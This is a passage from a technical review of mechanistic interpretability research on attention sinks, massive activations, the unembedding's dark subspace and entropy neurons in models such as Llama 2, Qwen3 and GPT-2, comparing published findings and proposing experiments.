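To find what sets the first position apart, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink*, fed random tokens to Llama 2 7B and measured how much the layer 1 attention output at each position varied from text to text. The variation was by far the largest at the first position and dropped sharply after it, because attention at later positions averages many value vectors, whose differences partly cancel.

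In the first experiment, the token at position 10 was blocked from attending to anything before it. It became a new sink, which is good evidence that the first token becomes a sink because it can attend only to itself. Repeating the experiment in Llama 3 8B gave the same result.

Next, they left the attention mask alone and changed the token's attention output o directly, using the average output μ over many random tokens:

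new output = μ + k(o − μ)

As k increased, the token became a dominant sink. Simply multiplying the whole output by k had no such effect.

The MLP receives a single vector, which has no variance, so it can't be responding to variance, although Li and colleagues conclude that high variance causes the sink. The BOS token's output doesn't vary from text to text, which is why they had to use random tokens, yet BOS is the strongest sink in Llama 2. Multiplying o by k keeps its direction, while increasing only its difference from the average turns it away from the typical direction. These two changes to the output suggest a simpler explanation, that direction matters and length alone doesn't, as one would expect from the quadratic amplifier.

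Li and colleagues use the same account to explain why repeated tokens, like first tokens, set off massive activations, an effect that Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) had reported in *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*. Averaging identical value vectors gives back the same vector, so every copy of a repeated token gets the same attention output as a first token.

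Further along, their results agree closely with those in the other papers. In the layer-1 MLP of Llama 2 7B, they found that the first token strongly activates hidden unit 7890, while later tokens barely do. This unit writes mostly to a few coordinates, including 2533, one of the model's two spike channels. Mao and colleagues independently list unit 7890 as one of the two dominant units in this MLP.

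Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, offer a different account of the signal. They model value vectors as having length 1 and the same cosine α with a common axis. If a token gives the attention weights p₁, p₂ and so on, the expected squared length of its attention output is

α² + (1 − α²) · Σᵢ pᵢ²

For the first token, the sum of squared weights is 1, so the output has length 1. With α = 0.5 and evenly spread attention, the length falls to 0.79 at the second token and 0.51 at the 64th. Peng and colleagues argue that MLPs detect the greater length at the first position and amplify it.

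The average length falls with position in the three Llama models they measured, but in layer 0 of Llama 3.2 1B it falls only from 1.04 at the first position to 1.03 at the second. A 1% difference is a poor way to tell the two positions apart. Li and colleagues also found that a longer output doesn't create a sink, which is further evidence against this idea, although their result comes from a different Llama model.

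Some of Peng and colleagues' other results fit an explanation based on the vector's direction better than one based on its length. In Llama 3.1 8B without a BOS token, the states at the first position point in almost the same direction across texts after two layers. The model also seems to mark the first position before the layer-1 MLP runs. After they subtracted the output of one confounding attention head in layer 0, the first-position states already formed a separate group inside the layer-0 MLP.

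The first token's isolation is thus the best-supported part of the explanation. It is still unclear how the representations of so many different tokens end up pointing in the same direction after one or two attention blocks.

### Which layer writes the vector

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, report that massive activations first emerge at a single layer in each of ten models. In Qwen3-4B, which they study in detail, the MLP at that layer produces the jump in activation size. They say the RMSNorm just before the MLP contributes, because the first token is concentrated on coordinates where the RMSNorm's learned weights are large. This resembles the single large input channel that Mao and colleagues found.

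The table compares the layers that different papers report, counting from 0. We assume that Shi and colleagues count from 1, which makes their Qwen numbers fit the others.

| Model | Cancedda | Sun, Canziani and colleagues | Mao and colleagues | Shi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 1 | 1 | 1 | |
| Llama 2 13B | 3 | 3 | | |
| Llama 2 70B | 2 and 8 | | | |
| Qwen2.5 7B | | 3 and 4 | | 3 |
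| Qwen3 8B | | 6 | | 6 |
| Models based on Qwen2.5 32B | | | 4 | 4 |
| Models based on Llama 3.1 8B | | | 1 | 5 or 6 |

The main conflict is over Llama 3.1 8B, and measurements by Peng and colleagues help resolve it. They report the average share of heads with a sink at the first position, starting the average at layer 0, 1, 2 or 3, both with and without a BOS token. From these averages one can work out the share in each early layer:

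| Model | BOS token | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | yes | 37% | 99% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | no | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | yes | 64% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | no | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | yes | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | no | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Without a BOS token, almost no head has a sink in layers 0 and 1, and almost every head has one in layer 2. The change comes right after the MLP in layer 1, where Mao and colleagues place the massive activations. This is strong evidence that the vector appears there and produces the sink from layer 2 on. The layers Shi and colleagues report for Llama 3.1 8B are probably too late, perhaps because their method detects later growth of the vector. Their method also gives different layers for the base model and its instruction-tuned version, which is odd because the two share an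 architecture and most of their training.

With a BOS token, almost every head in layer 1 already has a sink before that layer's MLP runs, so these early sinks can't depend on the sink vector. They must come from the BOS token's embedding and what layer 0 does with it.

Sinks also form before the massive activations in some Qwen models. Yang and Song found this with some prompts to Qwen3-8B. Shi and colleagues saw a sink in Qwen3-4B in the attention block just before the MLP that produces the massive activations. The vector is therefore a major cause of sinks in the middle layers, but heads can also recognize the first token without it.

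Mistral 7B v0.3 is an exception to the positional account. Removing its BOS token cuts the share of heads with a sink from 87% to 2%, and the sink doesn't return in later layers. Peng and colleagues attribute this to sliding-window attention, which kept later tokens from attending to the BOS token during training, so the model never learned to mark the first position. This is plausible, but they didn't test it by training two models that differ only in whether they use a sliding window.

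In some models, more than one layer may be able to write the vector. When Shi and colleagues removed the MLP from the emergence layer in Qwen3-4B, elevated activations still appeared in the middle layers, though they faded with depth, so other layers seem able to replace part of what the missing MLP does. When they instead removed the RMSNorm before that MLP, the massive activations remained but were much smaller. In Llama 3 8B, by contrast, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues removed every BOS sink by deleting one MLP's output.

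### How different tokens get the same key

Attention can use the massive activations only if sink tokens produce similar keys, and RMSNorm largely ensures that they do. Suppose a token has values of 1,000 and 500 in two spike channels and around 1 in the other 4,094. RMSNorm without its learned weights divides every value by about 17.5, leaving 57 and 29 in the spike channels and about 0.06 elsewhere.

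A second token with the same two large values but completely different small ones would have a cosine similarity of about 0.997 with the first. Almost everything that distinguishes a period from a BOS token has disappeared, so each head gets nearly the same input from both.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues observed this in Llama 2 7B. Spike tokens pointed in various directions before the MLP that writes the large values and in nearly the same direction after it, with cosine similarities approaching 1. A spike token's key is therefore approximately

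key ≈ Σ over spike channels of (normalized value × that channel's row of the key matrix)

With two spike channels, the key is a mixture of two fixed rows, and since the ratio between the channels hardly changes, it is nearly the same mixture every time. In practice, the paper finds that the keys of spike tokens occupy only one or two dimensions. (Llama also rotates each key by an amount that depends on its position, which this argument leaves out.)

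The learned weights of RMSNorm complicate this somewhat. Li and colleagues measured the first token's vector just before attention in layer 2 of Llama 2 7B, after the weights were applied. The value at coordinate 2533 was 1.26, and the mean absolute value was 0.0048. Without the weights, a coordinate that dominates the vector would have a value close to √4,096 = 64, so the weight on this coordinate must be very small.

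The spike is still about 260 times the average size of the other values. But there are 4,095 of those values, and with an average size of 0.0048 they form a vector of length at least 0.3, about a quarter of the spike's size. If a key matrix gives some of them large weights, they could contribute a noticeable part of the key.

An experiment by Shi and colleagues shows how much Qwen3-4B depends on the large coordinates. At the token with massive activations, they zeroed 10% of the coordinates before attention in the layers after the vector appears. They then tested the model on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions:

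| Coordinates set to zero | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 86.7% |
| Those with the largest RMSNorm weights | 87.5% |
| Random ones | 57.5% |
| Those with the largest activations | 29.1% |

Removing the largest activations reduced the model's accuracy to only slightly above chance on four-choice questions. Removing the coordinates with the largest weights did not hurt performance, which suggests that the spike channels have small weights in this model too.

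A fixed key produces a sink only in heads whose queries match it. Sun, Canziani and colleagues examined heads with and without sinks. Ordinary queries lie closer to the spike tokens' key than to other keys in the heads with sinks, but are about equally close to both in the heads without. The paper illustrates this with a t-SNE plot, which is only weak evidence because t-SNE can distort distances when it reduces many dimensions to two.

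Li and colleagues measured this more directly in layer 2 of Llama 2 7B by comparing the first token's key in each head with the strongest singular direction of that head's query matrix. In heads where the two were closely aligned, nearly every token had a positive score with the first token. These heads seem to have the sink built into their weights, whatever the text is about.

Yoo and colleagues found that sink keys in Qwen2.5-Omni are much shorter than other keys but point in nearly the same direction as the queries. A dot product depends on both length and angle, so a short, well-aligned key can get a higher attention score than a long one that is almost at right angles to the query.

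Setting the largest coordinate of the sink's key to zero removed most of the attention to the sink. Accuracy on DailyOmni, a test of questions about videos with sound, fell from 54.1% to 48.6%, and in a second model, SALMONN2+, from 51.7% to 37.8%. These drops are fairly large for a change to one coordinate per key, and they show that the models depend on attention going to the sink.

### Why attention to the first token adds so little

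Once a head attends to the first token, it adds that token's value to the residual stream at every later position. Cancedda explains why this does little harm. Let cₛ be what a head would add if it gave all its attention to token s, that is, the head's value and output matrices applied to that token's normalized state. With attention weights aₛ, the head's output is

Σₛ aₛcₛ = a₀c₀ + (1 − a₀)c̄

where c̄ is the weighted average over all tokens except the first. The output always lies between c₀ and c̄, and the attention weight a₀ determines how close it is to each.

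Suppose c₀ has length 0.05 and c̄ has length 1. The output can be as long as 0.905 if the first token gets 10% of the attention, but at most 0.069 if it gets 98%. Attending to the first token can therefore turn a head almost off, but only if c₀ is small, because the output cannot be much smaller than c₀ when nearly all the attention goes there.

In Llama 2, c₀ is small in every head. The BOS token attends only to itself, so its attention output is exactly the sum of the c₀ vectors and shows the combined effect of all heads without any change to the model. Cancedda plotted this sum in the layers where the sink is in place and found that it was much shorter than the contributions of a random token, and that a larger part of it was dark.

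The first token's contributions also had little effect on predictions. Cancedda measured how much the contributions reduce the entropy of the next-token distribution, a measure of the prediction's uncertainty. The reduction from the first token's contributions was always one or two orders of magnitude smaller than that from other tokens'.

The small c₀ vectors also help explain why the sink vector persists through so many layers. In every middle layer, the attention block adds their sum to the BOS token's residual stream, but the sum is so tiny that it leaves the sink vector almost unchanged.

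Massive activations can produce small values because RMSNorm removes the vector's length before a head computes the value. The normalized vector consists mostly of the spike channels, so c₀ is small if the value and output matrices together respond weakly to those channels. The key matrix has to map the same channels to a key that matches the queries. Multiplying the normalized BOS vector by each head's matrices would test this prediction about the weights.

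When most tokens give the sink nearly all their attention, the head adds almost the same small but nonzero vector a₀c₀ at every position, which acts as a shared bias. Yoo and colleagues argue that this bias is useful, at least in Qwen2.5-Omni. When they turned the head outputs of other tokens toward the sink's value, accuracy rose slightly on all three parts of a video benchmark, by 0.3 to 0.7 percentage points.

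Yoo and colleagues also removed heads one at a time. Removing a head that gave 76% of its attention to the sink raised accuracy on one part of the benchmark by 0.9%, while removing another that gave it 78% lowered accuracy by 3.4%. They take this as evidence that the values at the sink carry useful information, but the results also fit the idea that heads use the sink to switch themselves off. A head that is off for most tokens can still be essential for the few where it is on, so its average attention to the sink is a poor measure of its importance to the model.

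Cancedda's measurements on Llama 2 make it unlikely that the sink vector has a large direct effect on the next word, but they don't rule out an indirect effect. Later blocks read the residual stream through their own matrices, which can respond strongly to directions that have little effect through the unembedding.

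## Explaining why the sink vector lies where the unembedding responds least

The mechanism in Llama 2 is fairly clear, but it doesn't explain why training produces sinks or why the sink vector lies where the unembedding responds least. These are separate questions, because a sink's keys and values don't depend on the unembedding matrix.

### What sinks are for

The most common explanation is that sinks let heads add nothing, which is called the no-op account. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) describe a clear example in the first layer of Gemma 7B. One head attends sharply to the previous token when it is an apostrophe and otherwise attends to BOS. In their example sentence, BOS has the shortest value vector in this head and the apostrophe has the longest. The head therefore makes a large change after an apostrophe and almost none elsewhere.

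Output gates offer a test of this account. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models with various gates, and measured the share of heads with a sink:

| Gate | Set by | Heads with a sink | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 46.0% | 10.1 |
| One per channel | Current hidden state | 4.5% | 10.0 |
| One per head | Current hidden state | 6.4% | 10.1 |
| One for the whole token | Current hidden state | 31.2% | 10.2 |
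| One per head | Nothing (fixed after training) | 41.3% | 10.1 |

Sinks nearly disappear when each head has its own gate that responds to the context, and the model predicts text just as well. A fixed gate, which can't switch a head off for some tokens and on for others, barely reduces the sinks. This is good evidence for the no-op account and should outweigh the weak effect of a gate in much smaller pilot models.

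A model that has learned to use sinks still depends on them. Shi and colleagues found that moderately weakening the sink improved results, while removing it completely made them worse.

Barbero and colleagues propose a broader purpose. Each attention layer mixes information between tokens, and after many layers the tokens' states can become too similar to be useful. Sinks limit this over-mixing. To show how, they derive an upper bound on how much a small change to token i's initial state can alter token j's state after L layers:

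change at j per unit of change at i ≤ Cᴸ · Σ over paths (ᾱ₁ · ᾱ₂ · … · ᾱ_L)

C is the most any layer can stretch a difference. A path is a chain of positions from i to j with one step per layer, and each ᾱ is the attention weight for that step, summed over heads, plus a term for staying at the same token. If every head moves 90% of its attention to BOS, a step between two ordinary tokens keeps a tenth of its attention weight, and a path with three such steps keeps a thousandth.

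Researchers tested whether the sink limits mixing between tokens in Gemma 7B by changing one word of a text, such as "greatest" to "best", and measuring how much the states of all tokens changed at each layer. The change spread much further when they removed the BOS token. But Gemma normally receives a BOS token, so removing it puts the model in an unfamiliar state, which could also make it more sensitive. The test shows that the sink limits mixing in a trained model, but not that training creates sinks for this purpose.

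The two accounts hardly compete, since a head that adds nothing also mixes nothing. They differ mainly in what they predict about context length. Barbero and colleagues expect stronger sinks in larger models and in models trained on longer texts, and report strong sinks in 80% of the heads of Llama 3.1 405B. (This isn't comparable with the 99.0% that Gu and colleagues report for Llama 3 8B, because "strong" probably implies a higher threshold.)

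Sun, Canziani and colleagues, by contrast, found that raising the maximum training length from 256 to 4,096 tokens changed the share of heads with a sink only from 42.1% to 46.0%. At 4,096 tokens, leaving the first 1,024 positions out of the training loss lowered the share to 13.0%, with no change in perplexity. Late positions have the most tokens to mix, so sinks should be strong there under the over-mixing account. They conclude that sinks mainly help heads focus on nearby words. But they measured sinks on sentences sampled from web text. If most samples were short, the models trained without loss on early positions were tested at positions where they had received no direct training, so the result doesn't settle which account is right.

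### Sinks as tags

In both accounts, the sink adds as little as possible. Zhang, Khan and Papyan (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Outlier Features*, propose that some sinks instead mark the tokens that attend to them. In this mechanism, which they call "catch, tag, release", a sink catches the attention of a group of tokens, its value vector adds the same tag to each of them, and later layers use the tag to identify the group.

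The main example is a two-layer attention model that has to average the numbers after a separator. For the sequence 2, 4, separator, 6, 10, the answer is 8. Each token has two coordinates, one for its number and one for its tag. A number x starts as (x, −1) and the separator as (0, −s), where s is very large.

In the first layer, the score between a later number and the separator is s, while the score between two numbers x and y is only xy + 1. The 6 and the 10 therefore attend almost entirely to the separator. The value matrix reverses the sign of the separator's tag, so they become about (6, s − 1) and (10, s − 1). The 2 and the 4 can't attend to the separator, and their tags end up at 0. The second layer attends equally to all tokens with a large tag and averages their numbers, which gives 8.

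Zhang and colleagues' theorem shows that one particular set of weights uses this mechanism to solve the averaging task. It does not establish their claim that averaging requires the mechanism. The abstract of the later conference version, *Attention Sinks*, makes a weaker claim, that the mechanism can solve a problem and emerges when a model is trained on it.

The evidence from real models is suggestive. In Microsoft's Phi-3 Medium, Zhang and colleagues found a head in layer 3 with two sinks. The head's outputs were grouped by which sink each token attended to, and similar groups were still visible in layer 17. But tokens that attend to the same sink also tend to be near each other in the text, so they might be similar anyway. The conference version adds that probes can read information from the tags, such as whether a statement is true, but this doesn't show that later layers use that information.

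Tagging also requires a value vector large enough to detect, whereas a no-op requires a tiny one. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) shows how a sink can add a common component to every token that attends to it, but the derivation assumes that value vectors are about equally large at every token. The BOS token in Llama 2 clearly violates this assumption.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the no-op account describes the first token and that tagging describes later sinks. This makes sense, because a tag from BOS would be available to every token in every text. But in Llama 2 7B, RMSNorm makes the states of BOS and later spike tokens almost identical, so their value vectors should be almost identical too, and a period with massive activations could hardly give a different tag from BOS. One could check this inference by comparing what each head adds when it attends to BOS with what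 it adds when it attends to a period that acts as a sink.

None of these accounts requires the sink vector to be dark or long, and its length may have a separate cause. Many tokens attend to the sink, so it accumulates gradients from all of them during training. RMSNorm divides the gradient by the vector's size, so a longer vector weakens the gradient. McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, tested this by removing large channels one at a time from a sink. The gradient multiplied by the vector's root mean square stayed nearly constant, as expected. This could explain why a long vector is useful, but the length would have the same effect in any direction.

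### Staying out of the way of predictions

Perhaps the vector is dark so that it doesn't interfere with predictions. Cancedda originally expected something similar of dark signals in general, and Kuleshova and colleagues write that darkness lets BOS act as a sink without distorting the logits.

The problem is that the sink vector hardly ever reaches the unembedding, because late blocks erase it at position 0. Other tokens that attend to BOS receive the vector only after the value and output matrices have transformed it. In Llama 2, the unembedding also responds unusually weakly to these transformed contributions, but this is a separate fact, because the matrices can turn a vector that the unembedding barely responds to into one that it responds to strongly.

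A dark vector would still do less harm if the late blocks erased it imperfectly. If they cancelled 99% of a vector of length 1,000, the remaining 10 units would disturb the logits less in the dark subspace than elsewhere. But those units would directly affect only the prediction at position 0. If that prediction's loss rose by 4, the average loss over a text of 4,096 tokens would rise by only about 0.001. Periods and newlines with the same vector would add to this, and the increase might be larger early in training, before the late blocks have learned to erase the vector. Even so, avoiding this increase seems a weak reason for the vector to be almost entirely dark.

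One could test whether avoiding interference keeps the sink vector in the dark subspace by finding the part of the vector that remains in the final state and rotating it out of that subspace without changing its length. If the loss at position 0 barely changes, avoiding interference does not explain why the vector stays there in the trained model.

Non-interference remains a plausible explanation for the contributions to other tokens, because nearly every token receives them in many layers and no late block needs to have erased them. The same rotation could test this explanation. If turning the contributions toward visible directions raises the loss more than turning them toward other dark directions, then it is useful for them to be dark.

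### Making the key easy to recognize

The sink vector might instead be dark because being dark makes it easier for attention heads to recognize. Ordinary tokens have to influence the next word, so much of their content probably lies in directions that the unembedding responds to. A vector outside those directions could produce a key unlike any other token's.

Attention heads seem to need enough dimensions to separate the sink's key from the other keys. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues raised the dimension of each head from 8 to 128, the share of heads with a sink rose steadily from 4.1% to 46.0%. When they kept the total dimension across heads fixed, the share was 11.0% with 512 heads of dimension 8 and 52.1% with 16 heads of dimension 256.

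These results concern the space of keys, though, and each head maps vectors into that space with its own key matrix. To stand out there, a vector needs a direction that ordinary tokens rarely use and that the key matrix responds to. The unembedding's response to that direction doesn't matter.

The dark subspace also contains part of ordinary tokens' vectors. In the final layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, these 5% of directions hold about a third of those vectors' squared length. The share may be smaller in the early layers of Llama 2, but it would be a mistake to assume that the subspace contains only dark vectors.

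Llama 2 70B is another problem for this explanation. In the early layers, ordinary tokens still consist largely of their input embeddings, so a vector that has to stand out from these tokens should avoid the main directions of the embedding matrix. The sink vector in the 70B model doesn't avoid them.

We can decide whether separability explains the sink vector's location by measuring how much ordinary tokens vary along each band of singular directions just after the model writes the sink vector. If it does, ordinary tokens should vary least in the dark subspace, and especially little along the sink vector. The same measurement is needed on the keys, because a key matrix can amplify a small difference or remove a large one. If ordinary tokens vary as much in the darkest band as in the middle ones, lying in the dark subspace gives the sink vector no advantage.

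### Small weights on a few channels

The sink vector is concentrated in a few spike channels, and the unembedding may simply have small weights on those channels. This explanation fits best so far.

In Llama 2 7B, two spike channels make up nearly all of the BOS vector, and that vector is mostly dark, so some mixture of the two channels' axes must also be dark. This inference combines two separate results and seems fairly safe, but it doesn't show whether the unembedding responds weakly to each axis or only to the mixture.

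The response to one channel is easy to compute. If eₖ is a step of length 1 along channel k, then W eₖ is column k of the unembedding, with the normalization weights folded in. The length of that column is how far the step moves the logits. In terms of the singular values,

‖W eₖ‖² = Σᵢ σᵢ² (vᵢ · eₖ)² ≥ σ_c² · (share of eₖ's squared length outside the dark subspace)

where σ_c is the smallest singular value outside the dark subspace. If σ_c is 10 and the column has length 1, at most 1% of that channel's squared length lies outside the dark subspace. A column of length 9 allows up to 81%, so a column only slightly shorter than σ_c says little.

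With two channels, the columns can also cancel. If the vector is 1,000 on one channel and −1,000 on the other, and the two columns are nearly identical, the logits barely move even if neither column is short. Computing the lengths of the columns and of the combined output would distinguish these cases. Short columns would support this explanation, but if the columns are long and cancel, then the vector's exact direction matters and the weak response would still need explaining.

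There is some indirect evidence that the columns are short. Mukhopadhyay, Saley and colleagues (2026), in *Which the Eye Fears*, trained three Llama models and one Qwen3 model, and measured how strongly each block's matrices respond to channels with massive activations. For a matrix A with G = AᵀA and d channels, their score is

score for channel k = 1 / (1 + d · Gₖₖ / trace(G))

Gₖₖ is the squared length of column k, and trace(G)/d is the average over all columns. A column of average length scores 0.5, and a column of zeros scores 1. For matrices that write to the residual stream, they apply the same score to the rows that write to each channel. In their 1.28-billion-parameter Llama model, the scores correspond to these squared lengths:

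| Matrix | Median score for channels with massive activations | Squared length relative to average |
|---|---|---|
| Value | 0.75 | 0.33 |
| Query | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| MLP input | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| Key | 0.55 | 0.82 |
| Attention output | 0.51 | 0.96 |
| MLP output | 0.49 | 1.04 |

The first four matrices read the residual stream and the last two write to it. So most of the first four respond weakly to these channels, while blocks can still write to them normally. Keys are a partial exception, which makes sense if sinks need a strong key and a weak value. The scores overstate the effect somewhat, because Mukhopadhyay and colleagues take each channel's highest score across layers. Even so, nearly every massive channel scored higher than nearly every other channel on the value and MLP input matrices.

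The unembedding wasn't measured, but it also reads the residual stream. If it also responds weakly to the spike channels, like the matrices that were measured, that would explain why the sink vector is dark for it. This would also fit the 70B model, since the input embedding writes to the stream and so needn't have little weight in those channels. It wouldn't explain why the vector is dark for the input embedding in the two smaller models.

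McClendon and colleagues found a related pattern in the normalization weights of a 51-million-parameter model. At the layer with the largest activation, the sink's eight largest channels had weights of about 0.65 to 0.84, while the median for other channels was about 1.25. If the final normalization behaves similarly, folding its weights into the unembedding would shorten the columns for the sink's largest channels. But the pattern applied to all large channels, so the weights may be small because the channels are large, not because of the sink.

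A good comparison should therefore include channels that are large at most tokens. Sun, Chen and colleagues found 10 of these in Llama 2 7B and 25 in the 13B model, and none were spike channels. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) describes large dimensions in the last layer of several models that make frequent words more likely, so a large value doesn't have to be dark. If only the spike channels have short columns, the reason probably has to do with sinks, but if all large channels do, the unembedding is probably just compensating for their size.

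The squared column lengths are on the diagonal of the unembedding's Gram matrix, so anyone who has computed that matrix to find the dark subspace can make this comparison without a new experiment.

### When the vector becomes dark

Short columns could mean either that the spikes formed in channels that were already dark or that training weakened the unembedding's response to those channels. The matrix before training suggests the second explanation. In a random matrix with 32,000 rows, column lengths typically differ by only about 0.4%, so no single channel is dark, although some mixtures of channels are darker than others by chance. If the individual spike channels are dark in a trained model, they must have become dark during training.

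The choice of channels also seems largely accidental. McClendon and colleagues compared three training runs of Pythia-410m with different random seeds, and the three largest sink channels were completely different in each run. In the default run, they were channels 357, 130 and 966, which had settled into the top three places by about step 4,000 of 143,000.

No study seems to follow a sink's U-dark ratio through training, but several have dated related changes. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that the sink and the long BOS vector appear together around step 1,000 in Pythia 410M and 6.9B. In Mukhopadhyay and colleagues' 1.28B model, the MLP input matrices clearly responded less to the channels that would later carry massive values by step 2,300, but the MLP's unusually strong amplification of those channels was clear only by step 4,500. So blocks may learn to respond less to these channels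 before the values become extreme. The evidence comes from a single model, and Mukhopadhyay and colleagues note that the order doesn't prove causation.

The vector also concentrates slowly in a few channels. In Pythia-410m, the top three channels held 55% of the sink's squared length at step 16,000 and 99% at the end of training. Removing these channels at step 16,000 lowered attention to the sink by only 0.08. If the vector already lies where the unembedding responds least by that step, the unembedding's small weights on those three channels can't fully explain why.

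Pythia has about 150 public checkpoints per model, so it is a convenient place to look. One would first check that the final sink vector is dark, since this is known only for Llama 2, and then compute the dark subspace and the sink vector at each checkpoint. The explanations imply different results, both here and in models with sinks but no massive activations:

| Explanation | During training | Sinks without massive activations |
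|---|---|---|
| Non-interference | Dark before late blocks learn to erase the vector | Dark if the vector could still disturb predictions |
| Separability | Dark as soon as heads rely on the sink | Still dark |
| Small weights on spike channels | Darkens as the columns for those channels shrink | No special reason to be dark |

These predictions are inferences from the explanations, and nobody seems to have tested them. Sun, Canziani and colleagues have already trained models that could be used to test the last column. One has an extra normalization step after each block, which reduced the largest activation from 3,818 to 520 and left the share of heads with a sink almost unchanged, at 44.7%. Another replaces RMSNorm with a function that acts on each coordinate separately. Its largest activation was 153, and 61.0% of its heads had a sink.

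One could also intervene in training. When Mukhopadhyay and colleagues forced the value matrices to respond equally to all directions, massive activations still formed, and the query and MLP input matrices still barely responded to them. A similar experiment could force every column of the unembedding to have the same length. If the sink vector then works just as well without being dark, its darkness was probably a side effect. If training instead produces a mixture of channels whose columns cancel, something in training must favour a dark vector.

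## Checking what else the subspace carries

A token can have a large dark component without being an attention sink. Xu found that differences between texts are unusually large in the dark subspace, and the BOS vector can't account for them because it is the same in every text. In the late layers of ten models, the subspace made up 5% of the directions but held 7.5% to 33% of the variance, or 1.5 to 6.6 times its proportional share. Something that depends on the text must occupy these directions too.

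### Neurons that lower confidence

Stolfo and colleagues studied a few neurons in the last MLP block of GPT-2 Small that shift the logits of nearly all tokens by about the same amount. Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the softmax output, so this shift has little direct effect on the model's predictions. But the neurons have large output weights, which training penalizes, so the weights would probably have shrunk if the neurons did nothing.

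Entropy neurons are so called because they change the entropy of the model's prediction, a measure of its uncertainty. To find them, Stolfo and colleagues computed the cosine similarity between each neuron's output weights and every token's row of the unembedding, and looked for neurons whose similarities varied little across the vocabulary. The six neurons they selected write almost entirely into the dozen or so directions that GPT-2's unembedding maps nearly to zero.

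Entropy neurons work by changing the length of the final state. Suppose this state has length 3 with no dark component, and the leading token's logit is 5 above the runner-up's, which makes the leading token 148 times as likely. An entropy neuron then adds 4 units in a dark direction. The length becomes √(9 + 16) = 5, so the final normalization shrinks the visible part to three fifths of its earlier size. The gap between the logits falls from 5 to 3, which makes the leading token only 20 times as likely. The model is less confident, but the ranking of the tokens hasn't changed.

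Stolfo and colleagues tested this by setting one neuron at a time to its average activation. They measured the change in loss twice, once with the normalization working as usual and once with its divisor held at the original value. The two measurements were about the same for 100 random neurons, but holding the divisor fixed removed much of the effect for the entropy neurons. Xu estimates that about 80% of the effect passes through the divisor in GPT-2 and Llama 2 7B, and about 40% in Pythia. Llama 2 7B therefore uses the bottom of the spectrum both for its sink and for regulating confidence.

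If the entropy neurons work through the normalization, they should stop working without it. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) replaced the varying divisor in GPT-2 models with a fixed number, one normalization at a time, fine-tuning after each replacement. The entropy neurons became inactive. GPT-2 XL's loss rose by only about 0.03, so the model can do nearly as well without this way of regulating confidence.

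The exception was unfiltered text from The Pile, a large training corpus, on which the modified XL model had an average loss of 130, although its median loss barely changed. The average rose because the model was extremely overconfident on a handful of sequences. This would be expected if the model had lost a way to hedge its predictions. Unfamiliar tokens could also be the cause, because the problem disappeared when Baroni and colleagues excluded sequences with tokens that never occur in the fine-tuning data.

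Entropy neurons in the last MLP block can't create a sink, because no attention block comes after them. A high dark norm share in the final state may simply reflect a less confident next-token prediction.

### Do entropy neurons suppress copying?

Stolfo and colleagues also found that the strongest entropy neuron in GPT-2 Small responds to repetition. They gave the model 100 tokens of text, then repeated them. The model normally becomes very confident in the second copy. When they capped the neuron's activation at its average from the first copy, the entropy of the model's predictions in the second copy fell by up to 70%, so the neuron had been lowering the model's confidence.

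To find out what activates the neuron, they forced three heads that copy repeated text to attend only to the first token, which is the attention sink. The neuron's activation fell to about its level in the first copy of the text.

Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025), in *Context Copying Modulation*, asked whether entropy neurons also affect which source of knowledge a model relies on. They used prompts such as "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of", which a model can complete from the context ("Italy"), from memory ("France") or with something else. They then set the entropy neurons to their average activation and counted how many answers changed. As a control, they did the same to 100 random sets of neurons. The table gives the share of answers that switched to the context:

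| Model | From memory | From memory, random neurons | From neither | From neither, random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.0% | 1.2% | 3.3% | 0.4% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.0% | 0.3% | 2.0% | 0.7% |
| Phi-1.5 | 0.4% | 0.2% | 2.5% | 0.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 2.2% | 0.6% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.5% | 0.9% | 6.2% | 0.2% |

Tighidet and colleagues conclude that entropy neurons inhibit copying from the context, but the evidence is thin. At most 1% of all answers changed in any model, and only in Phi-1.5 and Mistral did more answers switch from memory to the context than with random neurons. Most of the switches were from answers that fitted neither source. Entropy neurons probably tip some close decisions toward or away from copying, but they don't seem to control which source the model relies on.

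### Dark parts that carry context

Dark signals in earlier layers matter far more for copying. Kuleshova and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 128 sequences, each made of 64 random tokens repeated once. A model can predict the second half only by attending to the first. They swapped the dark parts of tokens at the same position in different sequences, in four consecutive layers at a time, and rescaled each vector to its original length. They left the first token unchanged, so its sink vector stayed intact.

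In Qwen3-8B, copying accuracy fell by up to 95%, to nearly zero, when the four layers started anywhere from layer 4 to layer 20. The control, which swapped directions from the middle of the spectrum and did equal damage to ordinary text, left copying largely intact. For layers 8–11 and 20–23, the control and the dark subspace each had 205 directions, so neither the number of directions nor general damage explains the difference there. Llama lost less accuracy than Qwen3-8B, but more than it did under the control.

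The next test used questions with a misleading passage. In one example from the NQ-Swap dataset, the passage describes the star of *Crocodile Dundee* but replaces the name Paul Hogan with "Gyanendra of Nepal". A model counts as following the context if its loss is lower on the passage's answer than on the answer it gives without the passage. ConflictQA works similarly. For comparison, three other datasets contain yes/no questions without a passage, such as whether Tokyo is in Japan, so the model has to answer from memory.

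Because these texts differ in length, Kuleshova and colleagues shuffled the dark parts among the tokens of each text, again leaving the first token alone. The table shows the share of correct or context-following answers with shuffling in layers 20–23:

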